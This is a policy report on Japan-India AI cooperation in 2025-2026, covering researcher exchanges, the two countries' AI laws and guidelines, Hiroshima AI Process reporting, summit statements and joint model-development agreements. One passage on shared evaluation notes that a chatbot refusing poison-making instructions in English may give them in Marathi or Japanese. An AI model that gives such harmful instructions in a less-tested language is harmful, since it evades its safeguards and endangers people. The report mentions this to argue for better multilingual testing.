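At Kyoto, Aravind worked on combining classical control methods with algorithms that learn from data. METI then arranged an internship at Fujitsu, which had recently begun research on humanoid robots. There, Aravind could try out the theory on real machines. Fujitsu offered Aravind a permanent research job afterwards. JST's *From IIT Bombay to Fujitsu* gives the job's start date as April 2026, while JST's *A Look at LOTUS 2025 Part 4* (2026) gives February.

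The internship seems to have been the decisive step. Narishige Abe, who runs a robotics project at Fujitsu, told JST that it is hard to judge from interviews alone how a candidate solves unfamiliar problems or fits into a team. Abe added that companies struggle to reach the best students at places like IIT Bombay through recruitment alone.

JST chose this case to promote the programme, so it's a poor guide to what usually happens. Another LOTUS student, Neha, told JST of a plan to attend one more conference and then go home to finish a degree. LOTUS is designed for most participants to return like this, since they remain attached to an Indian university. JST has not published how many fellows later take jobs in Japan, and its five-year surveys can't provide that figure for the first fellows until about 2030.

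### Why so few Indians study and work in Japan

Japan had only 56,686 Indian residents in 2025, according to figures Time Weekly compiled from Japan's statistics bureau and Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That was more than double the 26,244 of 2015, but the 50,000 skilled arrivals planned over five years would still nearly equal the whole community. About a quarter of the residents, or some 14,000 people, were engineers and other technical specialists, and nearly another quarter were family members. Around 8,000 of the Indian residents live in Edogawa, the Tokyo ward that contains the Indian neighbourhood of Nishi-Kasai. Many IT workers arrived after 2000, when Japan eased entry for Indian programmers to help deal with the millennium bug.

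Even fewer Indians are in Japan as students. Time Weekly put the number at 1,685 in 2024, with a Japanese goal of 3,000 by the 2028 financial year. An article that JST translated from the Japanese newspaper Science News gave about 800, compared with 132,000 in the United States. Both figures look roughly ten years old, as American universities had more than 330,000 Indian students by 2023–24. The same article listed 158 engineering students from India and 3,568 from China at Japan's former imperial universities, which include Tokyo and Kyoto.

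The number who stay is much less certain. The same article stated that about 90 per cent of Indian doctoral students return home after graduating, but it gave no source and did not make clear whether the figure referred to students in Japan or to those abroad in general.

Officials mention language more than any other obstacle. In August 2026, India's skills ministry held a meeting on the Action Plan that focused on job training, Japanese lessons and cultural preparation, according to Prokerala's *India, Japan discuss roadmap to expand skilled workforce mobility* (2026). webindia123's *Tailored strategies, support needed to create new opportunities for Indian talent* (2026) reported that Japan's ambassador, Keiichi Ono, called the same day for a more targeted approach to different groups of workers. The language barrier probably affects AI researchers least. A nurse or a factory supervisor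 could not get by while still learning Japanese, but Aravind did, and Abe said that Fujitsu's research teams commonly work in English.

Aravind had some trouble finding a flat after accepting the Fujitsu job, and Abe wanted newcomers to get more help with moving and settling in.

Pay is likely to be a bigger problem than language for the very best specialists. The LOTUS allowance of ¥240,000 a month is meant to cover a student's rent and food, so it isn't comparable with a salary. For permanent jobs, American technology companies generally pay far more for AI skills than Japanese employers do. Foreign companies' engineering centres in India, usually called global capability centres, also compete for these specialists, because an engineer there can help build a leading AI model without moving abroad or learning a new language.

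Japan is also tightening its immigration rules under Takaichi while trying to recruit Indian specialists. The Action Plan created no special visa for them, and officials at Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that recruitment would take place under the existing rules. Time Weekly reported that checks on applicants were becoming stricter and that the highest fee, for permanent residence, was due to rise from ¥10,000 to ¥200,000 from October 2026. An engineer on a good salary can afford the fee, but the uncertainty about permanent residence may matter more to someone deciding whether to bring a family.

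The shortage of contacts between professors may be what holds LOTUS back most, though it gets less attention than any of these. In 2025 JST received more than 1,300 requests for joint research from India, mostly from the 23 IITs, but only 621 applications from Japanese institutions. Some requests may have overlapped or arrived too late, but clearly more Indian researchers were looking for partners than Japanese researchers were ready to apply. Aravind, too, suggested making it easier for students to approach possible hosts.

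JST has tried to help by accepting proposals from professors who have never worked together, according to its *Key Points of the LOTUS Programme*. It also planned a meeting in Sapporo in September 2026 for about 150 Indian researchers based in Japan or visiting on LOTUS (JST, *世界が注目するインド発の若手研究人材約150名が集結「LOTUS Programme Club 頭脳循環会議」を北海道で開催*, 2026).

For now the places go disproportionately to institutions that already have connections. IITs supplied 76 per cent of the people selected in the trial. IITH's *JST LOTUS 2025 Results Announced* reports that IIT Hyderabad, which has worked with Japan for years, had 40 projects in the 2025 round. That is more than one in eight of JST's total. The rule that the Indian side pays air fares may add to the imbalance, because it favours universities that can afford the tickets. JST's president, Kazuhito Hashimoto, argued that the rule leads the Indian side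 to send excellent people.

### Does India lose its talent?

India has reason to be wary of such programmes. Its taxpayers subsidise the IITs, and its government is trying to build its own AI models, so every specialist who settles in Japan is one fewer for Indian laboratories and start-ups. Hiru News' *Japan India vow cooperation on security and the economy* reports that India produces about 1.5 million engineering graduates a year, many of whom can't find stable work. Everyone may benefit if one of them takes a job abroad, but the target of 500 is aimed at a much smaller group, and India can't replace an experienced AI researcher with an unemployed graduate.

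The two governments answer that people and knowledge will circulate. In its Japanese summary of the exchange plan, MOFA looks forward to Indians returning with advanced skills to help India develop. Some features of LOTUS make this plausible, above all joint supervision, which gives the professor in India a share in the research and a reason to want the student back.

But JST's aims differ slightly from MOFA's. In its Japanese announcement of the 2025 results, JST listed as one of the programme's goals that talented young Indian researchers settle and succeed in Japan in future. In its English overview, it refers more mildly to future employment opportunities. Japan may reasonably want these researchers to stay, but a programme can't be equally good at keeping them and at sending them home.

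Japanese laboratories in India are another way to share the gains, because the staff, their salaries and much of what they learn stay in the country. Fujitsu already has one, Fujitsu Research of India. It helped a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and one at Tohoku University set up a LOTUS project in theoretical physics, according to ICTS's *Manas Kulkarni and Rekha Kumari awarded Indo Japan grant* (2025). Although the project doesn't involve AI, the laboratory provided the kind of introduction the programme lacks.

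More Japanese companies may follow. In June 2026 the Indian staffing company Quess and two partners announced a service to help Japanese firms set up AI and engineering centres in India, according to Japan Herald's *Quess, IGS & IPA launch Indo-Japan GCC corridor*. It was a sales announcement that named no customers. Such centres would be better for India than losing the engineers altogether. They wouldn't entirely remove the worry, though, because they would compete with Indian start-ups for the same engineers, and a Japanese parent company would normally own the patents.

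### What the July 2026 statement added

In their statement on AI, the prime ministers went beyond the 500, agreeing to encourage Japanese companies to expand AI research and development in India and to help Indian specialists go to Japan for internships, jobs and joint research. In January Motegi had spoken only of inviting people for research. A senior official at Japan's foreign ministry told reporters around the summit that India was "no longer a country to which Japan simply provides technology", according to Hiru News.

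The part about research in India is the more important addition, because it addresses the Indian worry most directly and doesn't depend on persuading anyone to move to Tokyo. Governments also have the least control over this part. The statement offers no tax breaks or subsidies and doesn't specify a number of laboratories, so companies such as Fujitsu will decide for themselves whether expanding in India is worthwhile.

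The July memorandum between METI and IndiaAI covers internships and other opportunities for advanced IT specialists from both countries. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides will add these to existing talent programmes so they can start quickly. METI already finds internships for LOTUS fellows, as it did for Aravind, and could do the same for other Indian AI specialists without setting up anything new. The published summary does not give the number of places.

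## AI rules, safety and cybersecurity

In 2025 Japan and India each chose voluntary guidance on top of existing laws over a strict, all-purpose AI law like the European Union's. Their general approaches were therefore already close when the officials met in Mumbai, and the "policy convergence" that MEA mentioned in April need not mean a common AI law. The remaining work is mostly practical, such as getting a safety test or a company report from one country accepted in the other.

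### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025. A government outline published by Japanese Law Translation gives two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology. The first reason seems to have counted for more. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the law deliberately avoids strict rules and penalties in order to encourage investment and experimentation.

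Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, places most of its duties on the government. The government must write a national AI plan, support research, share computing facilities and data, and train people. A headquarters of all cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister, coordinates this work. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI should try to become more efficient through it and must cooperate with government measures.

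If a company's recruitment software leaks applicants' personal details, Article 16 allows the government to study the case, consider what to do about it, and give the company guidance or advice. The Act provides no fine for ignoring that advice, though the company may still face trouble under Japan's separate privacy law. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, adds that the government may publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations. This is a plausible interpretation of Article 16, which doesn't mention publishing names and refers only to providing information and taking "other necessary measures".

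Article 13 of the Act requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and the government approved a set in December 2025. Japan helped write some of those norms through the Hiroshima AI Process, so any country that aligns its AI policy with that process also moves closer to Japan's domestic policy.

### India's guidelines and the laws behind them

India has no AI law. A committee that MeitY appointed in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which came out in November. They rest on seven principles, or "sutras":

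- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that people can understand
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The Indian committee wanted responsible innovation to come before "cautionary restraint", other things being equal, according to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks. The Information Technology Act of 2000 covers online platforms and cyber offences. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 regulates consent and the handling of personal data. Rules for online platforms, amended in 2026, require faster removal of harmful AI-generated content. Banks and insurers also answer to their own regulators. Only the AI-specific part of the Indian system is therefore voluntary. A platform that refuses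 to take down a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) can violate binding rules.

The committee acknowledged that this approach has weaknesses, since voluntary frameworks can't be legally enforced and companies need "meaningful pressure" to comply. It also found that it isn't clear enough who is liable when a developer, a business using the system and an end user have each contributed to some harm. Its recommendations included a national database of AI incidents, compulsory complaint procedures, human oversight in sensitive sectors and, in the long term, new laws.

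India was still building its AI governance institutions when the Dialogue took place. MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates policy across ministries, on 13 April 2026, eight days before the talks in Mumbai, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. An expert committee whose brief includes India's position in international AI forums followed within the week, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

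The new group has a strong economic slant. It will study the effect of AI on jobs and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It does not include the central bank, the competition authority or the data protection board, which help enforce the laws the guidelines rely on.

### Where the two systems differ

| | Japan | India |
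|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI Promotion Act, June 2025 | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 |
| Legal force | A law without penalties | Guidance, beside binding laws on data and online content |
| Coordination | Headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister | A group of ministries set up in April 2026 |
| Main emphasis | Faster adoption, competitiveness, national security | Wide access, development, protection of vulnerable groups |
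| Training on copyrighted works | Mostly allowed | Unsettled |
| Possible changes | The government must review the Act | Amendments and, later, new laws |

Bharti and Singh present India's approach as a "third path" between the American market-driven model and Europe's comprehensive legislation. Japan's approach also fits this description. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, places India nearer to the United States than to Europe because India focuses on opportunity and is reluctant to promote binding rules.

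The word "governance" also has a broader meaning in India. The Indian committee made recommendations in six areas, including infrastructure and training, so the term covers subsidised GPUs, datasets in Indian languages and courses for officials. Japan's Act promotes similar things, but mainly to support Japan's industry and its ability to do its own research. For a session on governance, an Indian official might therefore prepare to discuss access to computing, while a Japanese official prepares to discuss company transparency.

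Copyright is probably the widest legal gap between the two countries. Since 2019, Japanese law has let developers copy works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests. The Indian committee listed the use of copyrighted material in training as an open question and recommended amending the law. In December 2025, another Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to but would have to pay royalties. Data protection raises a similar problem, since the guidelines leave open how its principles apply to AI development. These gaps matter for the joint language models that both governments want to encourage, because a dataset that a laboratory in Tokyo can use freely might require payment or further permission in India.

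### What companies report under the Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process is the closest thing the two countries have to a shared set of rules. Its code of conduct lists 11 kinds of action that developers of advanced AI should take. According to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, these include adopting and disclosing policies for managing risk, and responsibly sharing information about incidents, security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards.

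Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. They answer structured questions based on the 11 actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check them, and filing a report does not certify that a company complies with the code, according to the OECD's register of reports. A company that files a vague report, or none at all, faces no penalty under the process. The only pressure comes from customers, journalists and researchers who read the reports and can compare a company's promises with its later actions.

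The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations, seven of them Japanese, promised to file under it. By late November, the register contained 2026 reports from Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC and Rakuten, but not from Abeja, Preferred Networks or SoftBank. There was no hard deadline, so those three may simply be late.

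India's government takes part in the Hiroshima AI Process, but few Indian companies do. India was among the first members of the Friends Group in May 2024, according to a list from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA, 2024). The associated Partners' Community had 26 companies and organisations in October 2025, none of them Indian, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the OECD's register, 11 Japanese organisations have filed at least one report. The only Indian organisation to have done so is the IT services company Infosys, which has filed twice and describes itself as the first from India to take part. Sarvam and BharatGen, the Indian model developers that MOFA named at the Bengaluru meeting, are not in the register, although the code was written for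 developers.

The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, five weeks before the Dialogue. It had grown to 66 members by then, and 34 took part. Nine sent ministers, but India was not one of them, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary projects (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The project leaders include the governments of Singapore, Thailand and Egypt, American and Japanese companies, and a South Korean school, but no Indian body.

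One of these projects shows how policy convergence could work in practice. Japan's communications ministry and Singapore's media and technology regulator are comparing the Hiroshima code, point by point, with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Japan and India could compare the code with the Indian guidelines in the same way. If both include a question about how a company tests for bias, the company could use one document to answer both, and the comparison would also show which questions appear in only one of them. Neither parliament would have to change a law. The benefit would be modest, mostly saving work for companies active in both countries.

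### The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India had its own chance to shape international principles when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits that Britain began in 2023, and the first in a developing country. The series began with a focus on the dangers of advanced AI, but the New Delhi summit emphasised spreading AI's benefits. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributed this shift to the wish of much of the world not to be left out.

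Japan co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which produced two documents relevant to its talks with India. The Guidance Note on AI Governance offers countries a flexible framework for strengthening their own rules and institutions, and 22 countries endorsed it, according to Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026). The other sets up the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools for checking AI systems, including benchmarks, auditing software and methods for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

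The Commons is meant above all for countries that can't afford to develop such tools. A health ministry could, for example, run a ready-made fairness test on a diagnostic system before buying it. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by the end of the summit. The countries included Japan, Britain and France, but not the United States.

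The New Delhi Declaration had much wider support. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration's mild wording helps explain why the United States, China, Russia and Iran are all on the list. The signatories "recognize" the Commons and "take note of" most of the other initiatives, and they describe nearly all of them as voluntary. The declaration gives Japan and India a common vocabulary, but they share it with all the other signatories.

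Japan also used the summit to promote the Hiroshima AI Process. On 17 February, its communications ministry, the OECD and Infosys were among the hosts of a session on the process's reporting framework, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

The Indian and Japanese projects now partly depend on the same OECD work to collect tools for trustworthy AI. Companies filing Hiroshima reports can refer to tools in the OECD's online catalogue. The OECD also asked developers to submit open-source tools by the end of March 2026, and planned to use them for the Commons as well. If an Indian laboratory adds a test for Hindi chatbots to the catalogue, a Japanese company could use it and cite it in its Hiroshima report.

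### The July 2026 statement on safety

When Takaichi and Modi met in July, they put governance, safety and cybersecurity first among the priorities for future rounds of the Dialogue. This time the two sides agreed on one text. PMINDIA's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence* differs from the Japanese version in little more than the order of the two countries' names.

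The two leaders reaffirmed the importance of the Hiroshima AI Process and highlighted the principles in the New Delhi Guidance Note, so each got support for the project that its own government had led. They wanted governance to be "interoperable" while respecting national laws, priorities and contexts. This is the clearest official statement of what convergence means, and it rules out a common rulebook. They also promised closer cooperation in the Friends Group, with more participation from the private sector and developing countries. India could start by persuading its own model developers to file reports.

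The two sides saw a need for more cooperation on model evaluation, capability assessment, tools and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions used to compare systems. Most work on AI has been in English, and a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison in English may well do so in Marathi or Japanese. Shared tests in Asian languages would therefore be useful to both countries. They would also fit a commitment made in New Delhi to develop [evaluation data] for neglected languages and cultures, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* describes.

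Brookings noted that testing is difficult even in English, because strong models quickly become too capable for existing benchmarks. It suggested starting by testing how reliably models perform tasks they are already known to be able to do, and two institutes with limited staff could manage that.

The two countries' AI safety institutes are the obvious bodies to do this work. Almost a year after METI and MeitY agreed to consider a joint safety programme, the prime ministers reported no joint test or study and did not name either institute. They only encouraged "relevant institutions" to explore cooperation through the Commons. Japan's institute was a founding member of the international network of such bodies in 2024. India was not a founding member, and the Indian guidelines still called for adequate resources for India's institute.

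Takaichi and Modi agreed that responsible design and risk-based safeguards are essential if AI is to help children learn rather than harm them. They proposed no age limits, tests or duties for companies. India had already done some work on the subject. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a document on AI and child safety among the results of the New Delhi summit, and the Indian guidelines identify recommendation systems that exploit children as a particular risk.

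### Access to models with strong cyber abilities

The most pointed part of the statement concerns frontier models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model can help a bank find and fix flaws in its systems, or help a criminal find them first. One solution is a staged release, in which a developer first gives the model to a small group of trusted users, such as software companies and government agencies, so they can fix the worst flaws before others get access.

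This works well for the first group, but a power company in Osaka or a hospital in Pune that is left out may stay exposed for longer, especially if attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere. The strongest models are American, so American companies and the US government largely decide who is in the group, as the government did when it restricted access to Fable and Mythos.

Takaichi and Modi responded that arrangements for evaluation, controlled release and trusted access should be based on risk and "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". They therefore accepted that developers should hold some models back, but asked for their own countries to be treated as trusted partners. They named no company or country, but the request makes most sense if addressed to the US government and American AI laboratories.

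India and Japan can't enforce their shared position because neither government controls a model of this kind. They also didn't disclose what access their agencies had to such models, or on what terms, so it's hard to tell whether they were trying to gain access or keep it. Asking together may help a little, since Japan is a close American ally, India is a large market for American AI companies, and a shared position is slightly harder to ignore than two separate complaints.

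The leaders also decided to cooperate more on using AI for cyber defence and on protecting AI systems, particularly in critical infrastructure such as power and transport. They didn't say which agencies would carry out this work or announce any joint exercise. The Dialogue's two chairs are well placed to follow up on the decision, since India's Ministry of External Affairs gives both cyber titles.

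### Do shared principles make a difference?

These texts place no binding obligations on companies and very few on governments. CPPR makes this criticism of the New Delhi summit as a whole, citing Amnesty International's complaint that such meetings produce "soft governance instruments" rather than real progress on safety. CPPR also warns that the Commons could remain only a repository, with nobody obliged to audit the AI systems that people use. The Hiroshima reports have the same weakness, since the companies with the most to hide can give vague answers or choose not to take part.

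A binding treaty between Japan and India wouldn't reach the American and Chinese developers whose models both countries use. A global treaty would need the United States to join, but the White House's Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the country "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The United States did endorse the New Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Brookings took this as a sign that it may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. For now, non-binding agreements are probably the only kind that can include all the main AI powers.

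Japan and India can also coordinate in international bodies with little effort. Japan belongs to the G7 and the OECD, where officials wrote the Hiroshima code and now run the reporting. India belongs to neither, but it has more credibility with developing countries and showed in February that it could bring them together. The two countries meet as equals in the G20, at the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, and in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD. The group plans to widen use of the Hiroshima reports and contribute to the Commons, according to its co-chairs' summary, published by the OECD (2026). The partnership looks like the most useful of these forums for Japan and India because it produces tools and data as well as statements.

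Either government could also give voluntary rules some force at home, for example by requiring a Hiroshima report from any company that wants to sell AI to its ministries. This requirement would cover American suppliers without a treaty. Takaichi and Modi did not propose it in July.

### Japan's plan to host an AI summit

Takaichi has announced that Japan will host "the AI Summit at the earliest opportunity", and Modi supported the plan in the July statement, which does not include a date or city. Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027, possibly in July (Casovan, 2026, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). Unless Japan organises a separate event, it will probably host in 2028 or later.

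A summit in Japan would be a natural place to bring the Hiroshima code and the Trusted AI Commons closer together. India's experience as a host could help, because Japan's international AI meetings have been much smaller. The Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo had 190 participants, while India opened the New Delhi summit to 300,000 people.

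## The July 2026 summit agreements and progress by December

The officials who met in Mumbai in April published no list of priorities, but their prime ministers issued one ten weeks later. Takaichi made her first official visit to India from 1 to 3 July 2026. On 2 July she and Modi talked in Delhi for about 90 minutes, according to the summit readout from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They then issued a general summit statement, a declaration on economic security and the joint statement on AI.

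In the general statement, PMIndia's *Advancing a Partnership of Strategic Convergence and Trust* (2026), the two leaders simply welcomed the fact that the first Dialogue had taken place. They went further in the AI statement, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. There they agreed to hold the Dialogue regularly, "involving relevant stakeholders as appropriate", and to aim for practical results in three areas:

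- governance, safety and cybersecurity
- infrastructure, models, exchanges of people and joint development of AI tools
- "AI for All", meaning wider access to the benefits of AI

The Dialogue now has a mandate from the prime ministers as well as the foreign ministers, but Takaichi and Modi didn't say how often officials should meet, which ministries should attend or what would count as a practical result.

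"AI for All" is the clearest change since April. The Japanese outline from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this area cooperation in third countries, a subject MEA left out of its Mumbai readout. India has now agreed to a text on it, although the leaders again did not name a first country or project.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called AI a "major sunrise sector" at a briefing that day, according to The Tribune's *India, Japan deepen AI cooperation across full tech stack*. The Wire reported that the two countries had signed sixteen agreements. PMIndia's official list of outcomes also has sixteen items, but these include three joint statements or declarations and a programme of anniversary events. Three of the sixteen are agreements between organisations working on AI.

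### Chips, data centres and open models

The leaders decided to "elevate" their countries to strategic research and development partners in AI. The title comes with no money or duties. Under it, they promised to cooperate more closely on data centres, GPUs and other computing resources, and semiconductors.

They also decided to jointly assess where the AI stack is vulnerable and where the two countries could help each other. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes this in Japanese as starting a joint analysis. The leaders did not put anyone in charge of it, set a deadline or promise to publish the findings. The analysts would presumably go through the stack layer by layer, asking who supplies each part, how many of the suppliers are in one country and how long it would take to replace them. The answers are already well known for GPUs, so the exercise could be more useful for less visible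 parts, such as the chemicals that chip plants use.

Economic security officials may do much of this work. The economic security declaration covers five sectors, including information and communication technology, under which PMIndia lists AI. The declaration also provides for a follow-up mechanism, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister TAKAICHI's Visit to India (Objectives and Outcomes)* (2026). The AI statement relies on the Dialogue for follow-up.

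In the declaration, the two governments committed to relying less "on any single country" for supplies in the five sectors, The Wire reported. The AI statement has softer wording about "resilient, diversified, and trustworthy" supply chains and does not mention the United States or China.

Takaichi and Modi also want AI that needs less computing and electricity. They mentioned efficient models and "optimized inference", which means running a finished model more cheaply. One common method is to store each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but only about 15 at 4 bits. It then fits on much cheaper hardware, which could matter more to an Indian hospital or a Japanese factory than access to the largest model. Its developers still have to check that it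 works well in less common languages.

The leaders favoured multilingual, open-source and specialised AI models, including ones for native languages and public services. They called on companies, investors and research institutions to "identify concrete problem statements", meaning to decide exactly what a new AI tool should do. Ten months after launching JAI, the two governments were therefore still asking others to propose many of the projects.

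Private deals focused more on chips than on AI models. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 129 business documents for the summit, about nine of them on semiconductors. The Japanese chipmaker Rohm agreed on a partnership with Tata Electronics, Sumitomo Chemical signed a memorandum with another Tata company on supplying chip materials within India, and Fujifilm signed one with the state of Gujarat on investing in a materials plant. Only a handful of entries mention AI or computing power. The emphasis on chips is roughly what one would expect given Japan's strengths in equipment and materials.

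Japanese companies had announced investments worth about ¥2 trillion in India since the August 2025 summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is twice the annual pace needed to reach the ¥10 trillion target in ten years. The ministry did not give a figure for AI.

### Did the partners sign all three agreements?

The English text of the AI statement has "[P]" after each of the three agreements, probably a drafting note for "pending" that nobody removed before publication. In the same sentence, the leaders welcomed the "signing" of the agreements, and other records support that they were signed.

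The evidence is strongest for the agreement on language model research. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) announced in *NII Concludes a Memorandum of Understanding (MoU)* (2026) that it had concluded the memorandum, effective 1 July. IIT Bombay (2026) confirmed in August that it had signed.

METI and MeitY signed their memorandum on AI development on Friday 26 June, before Takaichi arrived, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, India Sign Memorandum on AI Development* (2026). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists it among the memoranda exchanged at the summit.

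The only evidence for the memorandum between Sarvam and Preferred Networks comes from the governments. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed the signing in its Japanese outline, and the memorandum is number 100 on the ministry's business list. Neither company seems to have published its own announcement. There is little reason to doubt that they signed, but much less is known about what they agreed.

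### The four model developers

NII, BharatGen, Sarvam and Preferred Networks had all built language models before the summit. The table lists the sizes of some of their best-known text models, which may not be their latest.

| Developer | Type of organisation | Model and parameters | Main languages of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NII's LLM-jp project | Public research project | LLM-jp-3 (2024), 172 billion | Japanese and English |
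| BharatGen | Government-funded non-profit | Param-1 (2025), 2.9 billion | More than 22 Indian languages planned; Param-1 covers Hindi and English |
| Sarvam | Start-up with IndiaAI Mission support | Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B (2026), 30 billion and 105 billion | Indian languages |
| Preferred Networks | Technology company | PLaMo-100B (2024), 100 billion | Japanese and English |

More parameters usually let a model store more knowledge but make it more expensive to run, and a newer small model often beats an older large one. These four developers are also hard to rank by their results because they build for different languages and uses. For example, a good score on a Japanese exam is almost useless to a buyer who wants to know how a model handles a phone call in Tamil.

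LLM-jp is the most open of the four. Most "open" models come without their training text, but the National Institute of Informatics releases LLM-jp's training text, tests and finished models, so other researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does.

BharatGen builds AI models for text, speech and reading documents. IIT Bombay leads the group of nine Indian institutions that develops them, with support from India's science department and the IndiaAI Mission.

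According to *Sarvam stakes claim in race for sovereign AI* (Gupta, 2026), Sarvam presented its two models at the New Delhi summit in February as open-source systems for Indian languages and voice. The company described them as India's answer to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is ambitious marketing, but a model can be useful on a helpline for farmers without matching the world's best. India's Press Information Bureau says Sarvam developed, deployed and governed its whole platform within the country. This can only refer to the software and how Sarvam runs it, since India doesn't make the GPUs Sarvam trains on.

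Preferred Networks trained PLaMo from scratch on data rich in Japanese knowledge, according to the company's *Generative AI foundation models*. Retraining another company's open model would have been cheaper, but a developer that starts from scratch can choose all the data and isn't tied to someone else's licence. The company's *PFN Launches PLaMo 2.1 Prime with Enhanced AI Agent Functionality* (2025) describes a version released in October 2025 that can choose databases and other software tools to answer a request. Japan's Digital Agency decided to use the company's translation model for government documents, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN’s PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan’s Government AI Project “Gennai”* (2025).

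### NII, IIT Bombay and BharatGen: models for science

The three partners plan to work on LLMs that are better at scientific reasoning. IIT Bombay listed three kinds of work:

- multilingual models that can process scientific material across languages
- AI agents that gather and use information from publications, patents and research reports
- exchanges of researchers, students and datasets

A chemist in Mumbai might ask in Marathi whether anyone has tried a certain coating on a battery. An agent of this kind could translate the question into Japanese and English search terms, find the relevant patents, extract the materials and test results, and answer in Marathi with references. But it might mistranslate a technical term, miss an important patent or treat a patent's claim as an established result. The chemist would need to be able to check the original passage.

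This is the most promising of the three agreements as research. The partners have a defined subject, and both sides already get public money for this kind of work. NII and BharatGen both favour open models, so outsiders may eventually be able to test what they produce. But neither NII nor IIT Bombay published a budget, a model size or a completion date, and IIT Bombay's August notice describes plans rather than results.

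Differences between Japanese and Indian copyright law could slow the exchange of datasets, so the partners may have to start with openly licensed papers.

### Sarvam and Preferred Networks: the whole stack

PMIndia describes this memorandum as a framework for cooperation "across the full AI technology stack, including foundation models". The phrase has more substance here than in most government texts because Preferred Networks works at several layers of the stack. According to its company profile, it makes its own MN-Core AI processors, runs a cloud computing service and develops PLaMo.

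One experiment would be to run a Sarvam model on MN-Core chips. Engineers would adapt the software, check that the model still gave the same answers, and compare the cost per answer with that of an American GPU. If the Japanese chip were cheaper for voice services in India, the two companies could depend slightly less on American hardware. There is no sign yet that they have tried this. The governments published no budget, product or deadline for the agreement.

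Both companies also have other commitments. In March 2026 Sarvam joined a group of AI laboratories that the American chip company Nvidia had assembled to build open models. The members are supposed to pool data, computing power and evaluation methods, according to Business Today's *Nvidia ropes in Sarvam, Mistral, Perplexity in global ‘Nemotron Coalition’* (2026). This looks much like what Sarvam might do with Preferred Networks, but Nvidia is a far richer partner.

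Preferred Networks invested in Noetra two weeks before the summit and joined its project to build a Japanese model for robots and other machines. METI sponsors the wider programme, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). Preferred Networks has a second Indian memorandum on the July list, with the Japanese arm of Tata Consultancy Services. The agreement with Sarvam may still produce results, but it must compete for engineers with projects that have clearer plans.

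### IndiaAI and METI: support for developers

The third memorandum links the IndiaAI Mission with METI's GENIAC programme. The parties are a division of MeitY and a bureau of METI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. They aim to help companies in one country find partners, computing power and customers in the other, and don't plan to build a model themselves.

Adnkronos reported that the governments were due to sign a memorandum at the New Delhi summit in February. This is probably the same memorandum, since the contents are similar, in which case it was signed four months late.

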